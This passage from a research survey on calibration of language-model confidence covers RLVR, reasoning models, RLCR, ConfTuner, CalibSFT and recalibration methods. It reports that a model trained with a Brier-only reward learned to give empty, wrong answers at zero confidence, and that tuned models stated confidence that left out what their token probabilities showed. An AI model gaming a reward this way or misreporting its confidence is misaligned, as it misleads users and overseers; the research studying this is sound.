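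Its two question sets allow a rough check on whether the tuned models' confidence became uniform. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct got 43% right on PopQA and 62% on TriviaQA, with calibration errors of 39 and 34 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 82% on PopQA and 96% on TriviaQA. Its confidence therefore rose by about 0.7 points per point of accuracy (a responsiveness b of 0.7), and the other four tuned models in this breakdown are close to that. The five models' confidence was 20 to 40 points too high on both sets, but it still moved with accuracy, much more than GPT-4o mini's stated confidence did across academic subjects. This tentatively suggests that post-training did more to raise these probabilities overall than to make them uniform, but the comparison rests on only two question sets and on the table whose accuracy figures conflict with the main results.

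### Reasoning models and their two kinds of confidence

Studies seem to disagree about how well calibrated reasoning models are. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues conclude that RLVR produces extremely overconfident models. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), Yoon, Kim and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than non-reasoning ones in 33 of 36 comparisons.

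#### The probability of the final token

Yaldiz and colleagues used RLVR to train three small Qwen3 models on two tasks, answering multiple-choice common-sense questions and judging whether a message was safe, with 500 examples per task. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a one-token decision. The researchers used the probability of that token as the model's confidence. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B, with mean confidence calculated as accuracy plus calibration error.

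| Question set | Accuracy before RLVR | Implied confidence before | Accuracy after | Implied confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 67% | 97% | 74% | 98% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 79% | 98% | 86% | 98% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 82% | 98% | 88% | 100% |
| XSTest (safety of prompts) | 75% | 98% | 80% | 100% |

This is nearly pure domain-uniform confidence, but it existed before the researchers' own RLVR training. ECE fell in all 12 combinations of model and question set, mainly because accuracy rose, while the overconfidence remained. This is consistent with *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which found that RLVR changes a model's probabilities at relatively few points in a text and mostly reorders tokens that were already likely.

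However, the starting models don't seem to have been true base models. Huang and colleagues list Qwen3-8B as the tuned version of Qwen3-8B-Base, so an earlier stage of post-training could have produced the near-certainty.

Yaldiz and colleagues then investigated why the final token has such a high probability. They sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, and the decision had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of them. RLVR can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so there were almost no responses with lower-probability decisions to reinforce. They also replaced the reasoning in a response with reasoning from a different question that had reached the opposite decision. The model switched its decision in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability near 1. The final token mostly repeats the conclusion of the preceding text, and its probability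 measures how clearly that text points to an answer.

A model's overall confidence in an answer also depends on how often its reasoning leads there:

P(answer | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

where r runs over the possible pieces of reasoning. Suppose six out of ten lead to "safe" and four to "unsafe", each followed by a decision at 99.9%. The model's overall confidence in "safe" is about 60%, but every single response shows 99.9%.

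This also complicates the study's comparison with imitation training, which reduced Qwen3-1.7B's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 30 points to 7. After RLVR, the ECE was 24. The imitation-trained model answered without reasoning first, so its token probability couldn't simply reflect a conclusion it had already written.

#### The number a model states

Yoon and colleagues measured stated confidence by asking models to solve a problem, think about how sure they were, and choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The table covers three pairs on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, a harder set of factual questions. Mean confidence is again accuracy plus calibration error.

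| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | Implied confidence | NonambigQA accuracy | Implied confidence | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 72% | 85% | 52% | 81% | 0.16 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 73% | 77% | 49% | 69% | 0.35 |
| GLM-4 | 81% | 90% | 64% | 89% | 0.07 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82% | 85% | 57% | 78% | 0.29 |
| EXAONE-3.5 Instruct | 72% | 85% | 51% | 81% | 0.16 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 69% | 79% | 45% | 74% | 0.22 |

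The reasoning models stated lower confidence and adjusted it more between the two sets, though their confidence changed by at most about a third as much as their accuracy. Greater accuracy doesn't explain their better calibration, since GLM-Z1 was better calibrated than GLM-4 on NonambigQA despite being less accurate.

The written reasoning seems to be responsible. When Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on TriviaQA to remove alternatives and changes of mind, the model's ECE rose from 4 points to 16. Removing only the discussion of its own confidence raised ECE to 6. Ordinary models became better calibrated when their prompts included three examples of this exploratory style. GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 34 points to 13 without any training.

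The two studies therefore measure different things, and both results can hold for the same response. A model might reason about whether the Battle of Waterloo took place in Belgium or France, conclude that it was Belgium, write "Belgium" with a token probability of 99.9% and then state 65% confidence. The token probability depends on the conclusion already reached, while the stated confidence can also reflect the earlier hesitation. Neither number directly measures the model's knowledge before it began to reason.

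Yoon and colleagues' comparison doesn't test RLVR either, because the R1-Distill models learned by imitating another model's reasoning, as Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Thinking Out Loud*. Zeng's team compared two of these models with versions that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. The ECE of stated confidence fell in all 12 comparisons. For the 14-billion-parameter model, though, implied confidence on the four reasoning tests stayed within about a point of its earlier level, so the gain there came from higher accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model's confidence fell on three of those tests.

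One drawback of reasoning training was that models declined to answer factual questions far less often. On two sets of such questions, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model declined 2,492 times, the imitation-trained reasoning model 76 times and the version with reinforcement learning 63 times. Nearly all of the drop came before reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, both reasoning models of that size had a calibration error of more than 60 points, no better than the ordinary model's.

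Mei and colleagues found a similar limit in larger reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, which often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Across five question sets, calibration error rose as accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.69 for Claude and about −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. This is the pattern one would expect if a model's confidence hardly varies. When Claude and o3-mini reasoned for longer, accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, longer reasoning raised accuracy only a little and raised ECE by more. Working through a science problem can expose a mistake, but a model that recalls the wrong article of a statute on data transfers has nothing to check its answer against, and further reasoning may only make it more confident in the error.

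## Training models to state accurate confidence

Capping the margin in DPO limits how much false certainty training adds, but it doesn't teach a model to state its confidence accurately. Several groups have tried to reward or teach accurate confidence directly, and their methods work well on questions like those in the training set. The harder test for domain-uniform confidence is whether the improvement carries over to subjects the training didn't cover.

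### A reward for truthful confidence

In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward, and the second is the Brier penalty. A right answer at full confidence earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point. At zero confidence, both earn nothing.

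Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score on its own, the model does best by setting q = p, and its expected score is then p² points. Damani and colleagues give a longer expression for a truthful model, which simplifies to p². Since p² rises with p, the model also scores higher by choosing its most likely answer. If Article 29 has a 50% chance of being right and Article 26 has 30%, the expected score with truthful confidence is 0.25 for Article 29 and 0.09 for Article 26. Claiming 95% confidence in Article 29 would lower its expected score to about 0.05.

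This reward also penalizes uniform confidence when accuracy differs between domains. The earlier model is right 90% of the time in domain A and 50% in domain B. Under ordinary RLVR, its average reward is 0.70 points per answer whatever confidence it states. Under RLCR, the average is 0.53 if it states 90% in A and 50% in B, 0.49 if it always states 70%, and 0.43 if it always states 95%.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers, none of which were correct, while its calibration was perfect.

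Some other strictly proper scores can cause the same problem even with the correctness term. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors without limit, and a truthful model would expect

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is negative for any p between zero and about 0.65, so a model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence, which earns zero. Damani and colleagues tried both scores on a toy task of guessing the next draw from five options with unknown odds. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while the one trained with the Brier penalty got 34% right. But on real questions, the logarithmic version behaved normally and was only slightly less accurate.

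### RLCR on its training task

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but a third of the questions lacked one of the two paragraphs needed to answer them, and another third lacked both. In one case, no paragraph gave the nationality of Jacques Sernas, a Lithuanian-born French actor. A model trained with ordinary RLVR answered "American". The RLCR model answered "French", said that the text mentioned only his French and Italian films, and stated 40% confidence.

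On the standard version of HotpotQA, RLCR got 62.1% of answers right and ordinary RLVR got 63.0%. RLCR's expected calibration error (ECE) was 3 points, compared with 37 for RLVR. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.69 for RLCR and 0.50 for RLVR.

The RLVR model nearly always stated a confidence close to 100%, but the average token probability of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72. Its stated confidence therefore left out information in its token probabilities, as the trained misreporting explanation predicts. However, the base model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, so the model was not reporting its confidence well before RLVR either.

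Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without that analysis, the RLCR model's ECE rose only to 9 points. Asking the RLVR model to write an uncertainty analysis reduced its ECE from 37 points to 34.

### Training on confidence directly

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. After a model answers, they take the probability wᵢ that it gives to each possible confidence figure i from 0 to 100 and calculate the loss

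L = Σᵢ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model was 80% likely to write "90" and 20% likely to write "50". The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.70. Over many answers with probability p of being right, the expected loss is

p(1 − p) + Σᵢ wᵢ (i/100 − p)²

It is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to p. The method only requires marking each answer right or wrong, so nobody has to decide beforehand what confidence the model should state.

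Li and colleagues trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on HotpotQA. On new questions from the same dataset, expected calibration error fell from 48 points to 4 for Llama and from 68 to 10 for Ministral, but only from 63 to 42 for Qwen.

*Know When You're Wrong* applies supervised training to a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. It measures confidence using token probabilities rather than a number the model states. On multiple-choice tasks, confidence is the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. On open questions, the model judges whether its own answer is correct, and confidence is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

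This training reduced the average ECE of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034 over seven tasks, including news classification, school mathematics and trivia, and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. More reinforcement learning on the same data reduced ECE to 0.135, and DPO reduced it to 0.117, in both cases mainly because accuracy rose. DPO also lowered AUROC to 0.785.

The training examples for open questions came from the model's own correct solutions. For school mathematics, training on these solutions raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the original solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

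Better calibration also made the probabilities more useful for deciding when to look something up. Before training, most were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold for a search from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. After training, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

The final ECE was between 0.013 and 0.066 on every task, so one small model can have well-calibrated probabilities in several domains at once. But the training covered all seven tasks, so the experiment doesn't test transfer.

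### Separating reasoning from confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence either by stating lower confidence in its responses or by giving fewer of the responses to which it assigns high confidence. The second method reduces accuracy if those responses are right more often than the rest. The derivation for RLCR shows that the best possible policy is both accurate and truthful. This is consistent with the conflict, which concerns the direction in which training moves an overconfident model.

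DCPO rewards the stated confidence separately from the rest of the response. The reasoning and answer tokens get the ordinary reward for correctness. The confidence tokens get a reward that depends on how close the stated figure is to a target. That target combines the correctness of the response with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question.

On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B got 60.8% right with DCPO and had an ECE of 12.8 points. With RLCR, it got 56.5% right and had an ECE of 13.9 points. With ordinary RLVR, it got 60.4% right when it didn't have to state its confidence. When it did have to, it got 57.4% right and had an ECE of 37.2 points.

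Whether RLCR lowers accuracy may depend on the details of training. In their study of confidence priors, Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR problems. RLCR scored 65.3% on mathematics tests, compared with 64.7% for DCPO and 64.2% for ordinary RLVR.

DCPO also has a theoretical weakness. Ma and colleagues base their guarantee of truthful confidence on a strictly proper score, but their reward is based on the absolute gap between confidence and target, which isn't strictly proper. Suppose a model gets seven out of ten attempts at a question right but can't tell which, and the target gives equal weight to the group's success rate and whether the individual response is right. The target is then 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average absolute gap is smallest if the model always states 85%, whereas the average squared gap is smallest at the true figure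 of 70%. Using only the group's success rate as the target avoids this problem, but gives right and wrong responses to a question the same target.

### When training settles on a few values

Reinforcement learning can reward a model only for confidence levels that it states. Wang and colleagues call the distribution of stated confidence before training the "confidence prior". They sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly came with high stated confidence.

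They show that this slows learning. If a model states confidence i with probability πᵢ, the gradient that changes how often it does so is

πᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating i and ū is the model's average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model chooses between stating 95% and 30%. If it states 30% only once in a hundred times, the gradient towards that better figure is 0.004. If it stated 30% half the time, the gradient would be 0.11, about 25 times as large. There is also a 92% chance that none of eight attempts states 30%, in which case the model gets no direct evidence that the lower figure pays better.

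ConfTuner's loss covers every possible confidence figure, so it doesn't depend on which one the model samples. But the gradient for each figure is still proportional to the model's probability of producing it, which may help explain why Qwen improved so little.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its eight responses to a question contained, on average, about five or fewer different confidence figures. During training with RLCR and two similar methods, including DCPO, ECE fell from about 25 points to between 8 and 14, but AUROC also fell, from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The models had lowered their confidence overall but become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On separate mathematics tests, though, RLCR raised average AUROC from the original model's 0.72 to 0.82.

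After RLCR, the model's confidence still varied too little between tests of different difficulty. It got 91% right on MATH-500 and 52% on the harder MinervaMath, a drop of 39 points, but its mean confidence fell by only about 10 points. That is a responsiveness b of 0.25, even though both tests cover mathematics and the reward penalizes exactly this error. A proper scoring rule makes truthful confidence the best policy, but training may not produce it if the model rarely tries the confidence values it needs.

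Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and the response's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 40% of the responses are right, the right ones get 70% and the wrong ones 20%. They then select equal numbers of examples for each confidence figure, so the model trains on low figures as often as high ones. It learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

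Starting RLCR from this model reduced average ECE on mathematics from 14.5 to 8.6 points. The correlation between mean confidence and accuracy across eight mathematics tests rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

### Transfer to other domains

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained models on six other question sets. Average ECE was 46 points for ordinary RLVR, 40 for the base model and 21 for RLCR, which was also slightly more accurate than the other two. A separate classifier trained to judge the RLVR model's answers had an ECE of 7 points on HotpotQA, almost as good as RLCR's, but 24 points on the other sets.

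The separate results show how much confidence varied between domains. The table covers the four sets where accuracy and ECE give the closest estimates of mean confidence, assuming the calibration errors within each set were mostly in the same direction.

| Question set | RLVR accuracy | RLVR confidence | RLCR accuracy | RLCR confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 100% | 12% | about 46% |
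| TriviaQA | 62% | 100% | 61% | 55–67% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80% | 100% | 86% | about 66% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 100% | 91% | about 61% |

The RLVR model was completely uniform, with a constant confidence of 100%. RLCR's confidence was mostly near 60%. From SimpleQA to CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 79 points and RLCR's confidence by about 15, so b was roughly 0.19. A model that gave the same answers but always stated 60% confidence would have had an average ECE of 23 points over the six sets, only slightly worse than RLCR's 21.

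Within each set, RLCR did much better than a constant figure, with an average AUROC of 0.68, although its AUROC was lower on SimpleQA (0.60) and graduate-level science (0.55). The training therefore taught the model more about which of its answers to doubt than about how reliable it is in each domain.

The version of RLCR trained on mathematics was worse at this. By the same calculation, it stated about 66% confidence on SimpleQA, where it was right 12% of the time, and about 56% on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 90% of the time.

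ConfTuner's improvements also carried over in part to datasets outside its training. Averaged over four of these, ECE fell from 23 points to 13 for Llama, from 31 to 25 for Qwen and from 38 to 21 for Ministral. Training on percentages also helped when the models had to state their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low". However, Qwen's ECE on school mathematics stayed at 13 points.

CalibSFT improved transfer further. The average ECE on eight sets of other questions was 47 points for the original Qwen3-8B and, after training on mathematics, 52 for ordinary RLVR, 31 for RLCR and 18 for RLCR with CalibSFT. The table shows six of these sets, with mean confidence calculated as accuracy plus ECE. These confidence figures are fairly reliable for plain RLCR, because overconfidence caused nearly all of its calibration error, but less certain in the last column.

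| Question set | RLCR accuracy | RLCR implied confidence | With CalibSFT: accuracy | With CalibSFT: implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66% | 86% | 66% | 77% |
| TriviaQA | 55% | 79% | 55% | 66% |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 48% | 63% | 50% | 56% |
| LiveBench (reasoning) | 32% | 61% | 42% | 50% |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 25% | 81% | 25% | 61% |
| PopQA (facts) | 21% | 69% | 21% | 53% |

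A line fitted to these figures has a slope b of about 0.24 with RLCR alone and 0.37 with CalibSFT. With RLCR alone, the model was only about 4 points less confident on WebQuestions than on HotpotQA, though its accuracy was 41 points lower (25% versus 66%). CalibSFT widened the confidence gap to about 16 points, still much smaller than the accuracy gap.

#### Two kinds of uncertainty

One reason for poor transfer may be that confidence depends on different things in different tasks. *Confidence is Not Universal* (2026) divides tasks into two families, one centered on reasoning and the other on retrieving or copying information. Training a model to state accurate confidence on some reasoning tasks often improved its calibration on others without reducing accuracy. Training on retrieval tasks likewise carried over to other retrieval tasks. But training on one family made both calibration and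 accuracy worse on the other.

Separating uncertainty about the reasoning from uncertainty about whether the model had found the right evidence allowed supervised fine-tuning alone to restore transfer between the families.

When a model has to find the article on transfers abroad in the full text of the Saudi data protection law, the main risk is that it picks the wrong passage. When it is given that article, Article 29, and has to decide whether a particular transfer is lawful, the main risk is that it misapplies the rule. A model that has learned to lower its confidence when its reasoning contains a doubtful step may not do so when it copies from the wrong article, because there may be no doubtful step to notice.

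Confidence training on reasoning tasks can also change the reasoning. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, found that models trained with supervised confidence wrote longer answers when their confidence was low and often checked their work, without being trained to do so. The same behavior appeared on reasoning tasks outside the training set. *Confidence is Not Universal* reports similar changes in its reasoning family.

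Other experiments don't show the same harm between families. RLCR training on HotpotQA, which requires finding evidence in supplied paragraphs, reduced ECE on the competition problems of MATH-500 from the base model's 49 points to 19, with almost no loss of accuracy. Perhaps HotpotQA transfers unusually well because it also requires reasoning in several steps. The training method may matter too. Training on mathematics with CalibSFT, without reinforcement learning, lowered the average AUROC on other kinds of questions from 0.66 to 0.61, and adding RLCR raised it to 0.71. Supervised training alone still reduced ECE and slightly raised accuracy, so it harmed only discrimination.

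A model may also lose accuracy in another domain for a simpler reason than incompatible kinds of uncertainty. Damani and colleagues gave one model a short round of supervised training before RLCR on mathematics, and its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without that round. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, as if every question were an arithmetic problem. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

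*Confidence is Not Universal* still identifies a real difficulty, and *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* supports it with a different kind of evidence. The second study varied how models arrived at their answers, for example by degrading part of their memory, cutting their reasoning short or supplying evidence. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration, and some stayed highly confident after losing much of their ability. A model that learns how much to trust its reasoning in mathematics may therefore still misjudge how well it remembers a statute, even if it is equally accurate on both kinds of question.

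## Correcting confidence without retraining

Most organizations that use a language model can't retrain it. If they know how often it is right in each domain, they can still correct its stated confidence, a process called recalibration.

### Recalibration by domain

The basic method has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers in each domain, have the model answer them and state its confidence, and mark each answer right or wrong.
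2. Within each domain, group the answers by stated confidence.
3. Calculate the share of right answers in each group.
4. When the model answers a new question, replace its stated confidence with the share for that domain and confidence level.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. A company tests it and finds that it answers 176 of 200 science questions correctly (88%) and 110 of 200 legal questions correctly (55%). Because the stated confidence never varies, the company's software replaces "90%" with the model's accuracy in each domain, 88% in science and 55% in law. The table compares these separate corrections with a single correction for both domains.

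| Correction | Confidence in science | Confidence in law | Brier score | AUROC over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| One for both domains | 71.5% | 71.5% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| One for each domain | 88% | 55% | 0.18 | 0.70 |

Correcting each domain separately makes average confidence match accuracy in both domains and warns users about legal answers in general. But every legal answer now has a stated confidence of 55%, so a user still can't tell which 45 in 100 are wrong. If the model had stated a range of confidence levels in law, the correction could have preserved any information in those differences but not added to it. The AUROC in the table rises only because the two domains get different corrections, and it remains 0.50 within each domain.

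A single correction fails whenever calibration differs between domains, as it often does. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports much larger calibration errors in logic than in trivia. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error in logic was 34 points when the model stated its confidence before solving the problems and 47 points when it did so afterwards. A correction based on confidence stated beforehand therefore wouldn't suit confidence stated afterwards.

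### Guarantees for groups of questions

Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, define a formal standard for calibration within groups. Confidence is QA-calibrated (the letters stand for "question and answer") if, for every confidence level p and every group s,

Pr(answer is right | confidence = p, group = s) = p

This is the requirement of multicalibration, limited to groups that don't overlap.

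Their method works with any fixed set of groups. It sorts the labeled answers in each group into bins by stated confidence, with about the same number in each bin, and replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. If every bin contains at least b labeled answers, then with probability at least 1 − α, every corrected figure is within ε of the true accuracy, where

ε = √[ln(2N / (bα)) / (2(b − 1))] + ν

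Here N is the total number of labeled answers, and ν allows for errors in the labels. With 5,000 correctly labeled answers, 400 per bin and α = 0.01, ε is about 0.10. Nine subjects with five confidence levels each would make 45 bins, so a guarantee of this kind would require about 22,500 labels at about 500 per bin.

A company can use far fewer labeled questions if it accepts a rougher estimate. In the example above, 200 legal questions give an accuracy of 55% with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. It can't avoid labeling by asking the model how accurate it is in each subject, because most of the models Yin and colleagues tested would have done better by giving the same figure for every subject.

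Manggala and colleagues tested their method on MMLU with a Mistral model and a Gemma model. They grouped question-and-answer pairs automatically, using a small language model to represent each pair as a list of numbers and then putting similar pairs together. Before correction, the average calibration error within groups was 53 to 64 points. Ordinary binning, which doesn't use the groups, reduced it to between 35 and 39 points. The version of their method that generally worked best reduced it to between 15 and 18, partly by using the pattern in the rest of the data to help correct groups with few labels. Because the grouping was automatic, these figures don't show how well the method would work for named subjects such as law.

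Bad labels can undermine all of this, because a right answer marked wrong looks exactly like overconfidence if the model was sure of it. If label errors could shift the accuracy in a bin by 10 points, guaranteeing a result within 15 points takes more than 1,000 answers per bin instead of about 250. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* describes a manual check of every apparent error on a small trivia test, which raised one model's measured accuracy from 86% to 91% and the other's from 88% to 92%.

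A question can belong to several groups, each of which might need a different correction. For example, a question about data transfers under Saudi law concerns law, Saudi Arabia and article numbers. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) use an algorithm that finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, giving more weight to combinations that cover more answers. It shifts the confidence of those answers to remove the error, then repeats until only small errors remain. To form the groups, they cluster similar prompts or have the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Some combinations contain very few answers, so the algorithm can fit chance patterns. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this risk by correcting larger sets together, such as all answers in a group at or below a certain confidence.

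### New domains and new versions

When a question fits none of the groups, Manggala and colleagues use a correction fitted to all the labeled data. In the earlier example, this would assign 71.5% confidence to an answer about medicine, whatever the model's accuracy there.

No method can guarantee a better result without labels from the new domain. Suppose the questions and the model's stated confidence look the same in two new domains, but the model is right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any single confidence figure applied to both will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this result in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*.

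They also tested how well corrections transfer in practice. In eight domains, including mathematics, programming and summarizing, thirteen models estimated the probability that another model's answer was right. The researchers fitted a correction in one domain and applied it in another, for 1,176 transfers. One standard correction made the estimates worse in 34% of cases when fitted in a different domain. Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, made them worse in only 9% when fitted to 16 labeled answers from the new domain. Each transfer had only 24 test questions, and a model may rate its own answers differently from another model's.

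Temperature scaling needs few labels because it adjusts only a single number, which moves every confidence figure towards 50% or away from it. It can't move a figure from above 50% to below, so it couldn't fully correct GPT-4o mini's confidence on the law questions in MMLU-Pro, where only 39% of its answers were right.

A correction also goes out of date when the developer updates the model. If an update raised legal accuracy from 55% to 75%, the old correction would make the model 20 points underconfident. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of test items whenever the provider, model version or settings change. A newer version can be worse in some respects. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive Llama models on a small set of survey questions, and the newest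 matched the human data worst. That test didn't measure confidence in answers, so it is only an analogy.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, rewording the question about the same answers without changing its meaning moved 4% to 9% of them across an 80% confidence threshold. A company should therefore collect its labeled data with the same prompt it will use later.

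### Putting the corrected figure into words

A corrected confidence number doesn't help readers who see only the wording of an answer. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the wording. Language models rate how confident an answer sounds, and a correction fitted to labeled answers adjusts that rating. The system then looks up hedging phrases that convey the corrected level, and another model rewrites the answer with them. In tests of five models on three question sets, this improved calibration by up to 58% when the correction was fitted to answers from the same question set. As with any recalibration, "possibly Article 26" would reflect how reliable answers in that group usually are, not new evidence about Article 26.

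Asking the model for better wording takes fewer resources. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) first measured how well 16 models' wording matched their intrinsic confidence on ten question sets, using cMFG, the faithfulness measure that gives every level of intrinsic confidence equal weight. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. A model that never hedges would score about 0.5.

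MetaFaith uses a language model to write instructions for the model that will answer the questions. The most successful instructions describe that model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging language. They raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to express uncertainty, and largely preserved accuracy. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

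The researchers also removed the description of self-awareness and kept the hedging advice. The table shows cMFG on PopQA's obscure factual questions, averaged over instructions written by two models.

| Model | Simple request | Hedging advice only | Full MetaFaith instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
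| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Hedging advice alone produced at least half of each model's improvement. The final scores don't show whether these models learned which answers to hedge, because a model that hedges every answer to the same moderate degree can also score 0.75.

Liu and colleagues tested MetaFaith on question sets from six domains, including mathematics, science and general knowledge, and the same instructions helped in all of them. But even perfectly faithful wording would leave errors unhedged when a tuned model is nearly certain of them and repeats them in every sample. Gani and colleagues also found that a prompt for faithful wording barely helped reasoning models.

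### Presenting the answer as the user's

Confidence can also depend on whose answer the model thinks it is judging. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, researchers showed six open models MMLU questions, each with one of its four options given as the answer. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and the model then rated how likely the answer was to be right. The rating was the probability the model assigned to the word "true", a percentage, or a point on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

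Average confidence was 16, 18 and 27 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and calibration error was 10, 18 and 26 points higher. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with calibration errors 8 to 11 points higher. The researchers therefore suggest a simple remedy, which is to send the question and answer back to the model as if the user had written both, and then ask for a rating.

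The MMLU results probably exaggerate the benefit. The models rated all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers they saw were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. Even with the remedy, the ratings for the four options added up to between 135% and 243% on average, when they should have added up to 100%.

The remedy also improved average calibration in school mathematics, on common misconceptions and on MMLU questions without answer options, but the size of the change didn't follow a consistent pattern. When Qwen3-30B gave percentages, the remedy lowered its confidence by 35 points on MMLU and by less than one point in school mathematics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reductions were 8 points on MMLU and 30 in school mathematics. The remedy can reduce overconfidence in general, but there is little sign that it reduces confidence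 most where a model is weakest. The study also combines MMLU's 57 subjects, so it doesn't compare individual subjects such as law and physics.

### Merging a model with its base version

Organizations with access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can undo part of post-training without any further training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended base models with their tuned versions. In the simplest form, each weight in the merged model is

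θ = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_tuned

where λ is the share that comes from the tuned model. Their main results use a curved path between the two sets of weights, but straight-line blending worked similarly.

The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B on the MMLU-Pro exam, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Confidence is intrinsic, based on the probabilities of the answer options, and its mean is estimated as accuracy plus calibration error. The responsiveness b is the slope of a line fitted to the three sets.

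| Measure | Base | 50% tuned | 90% tuned | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 42% | 44% | 41% | 40% |
| MMLU-Pro confidence | 45% | 71% | 84% | 93% |
| GPQA accuracy | 35% | 35% | 33% | 34% |
| GPQA confidence | 39% | 62% | 80% | 93% |
| BBH accuracy | 54% | 62% | 62% | 63% |
| BBH confidence | 57% | 76% | 88% | 96% |
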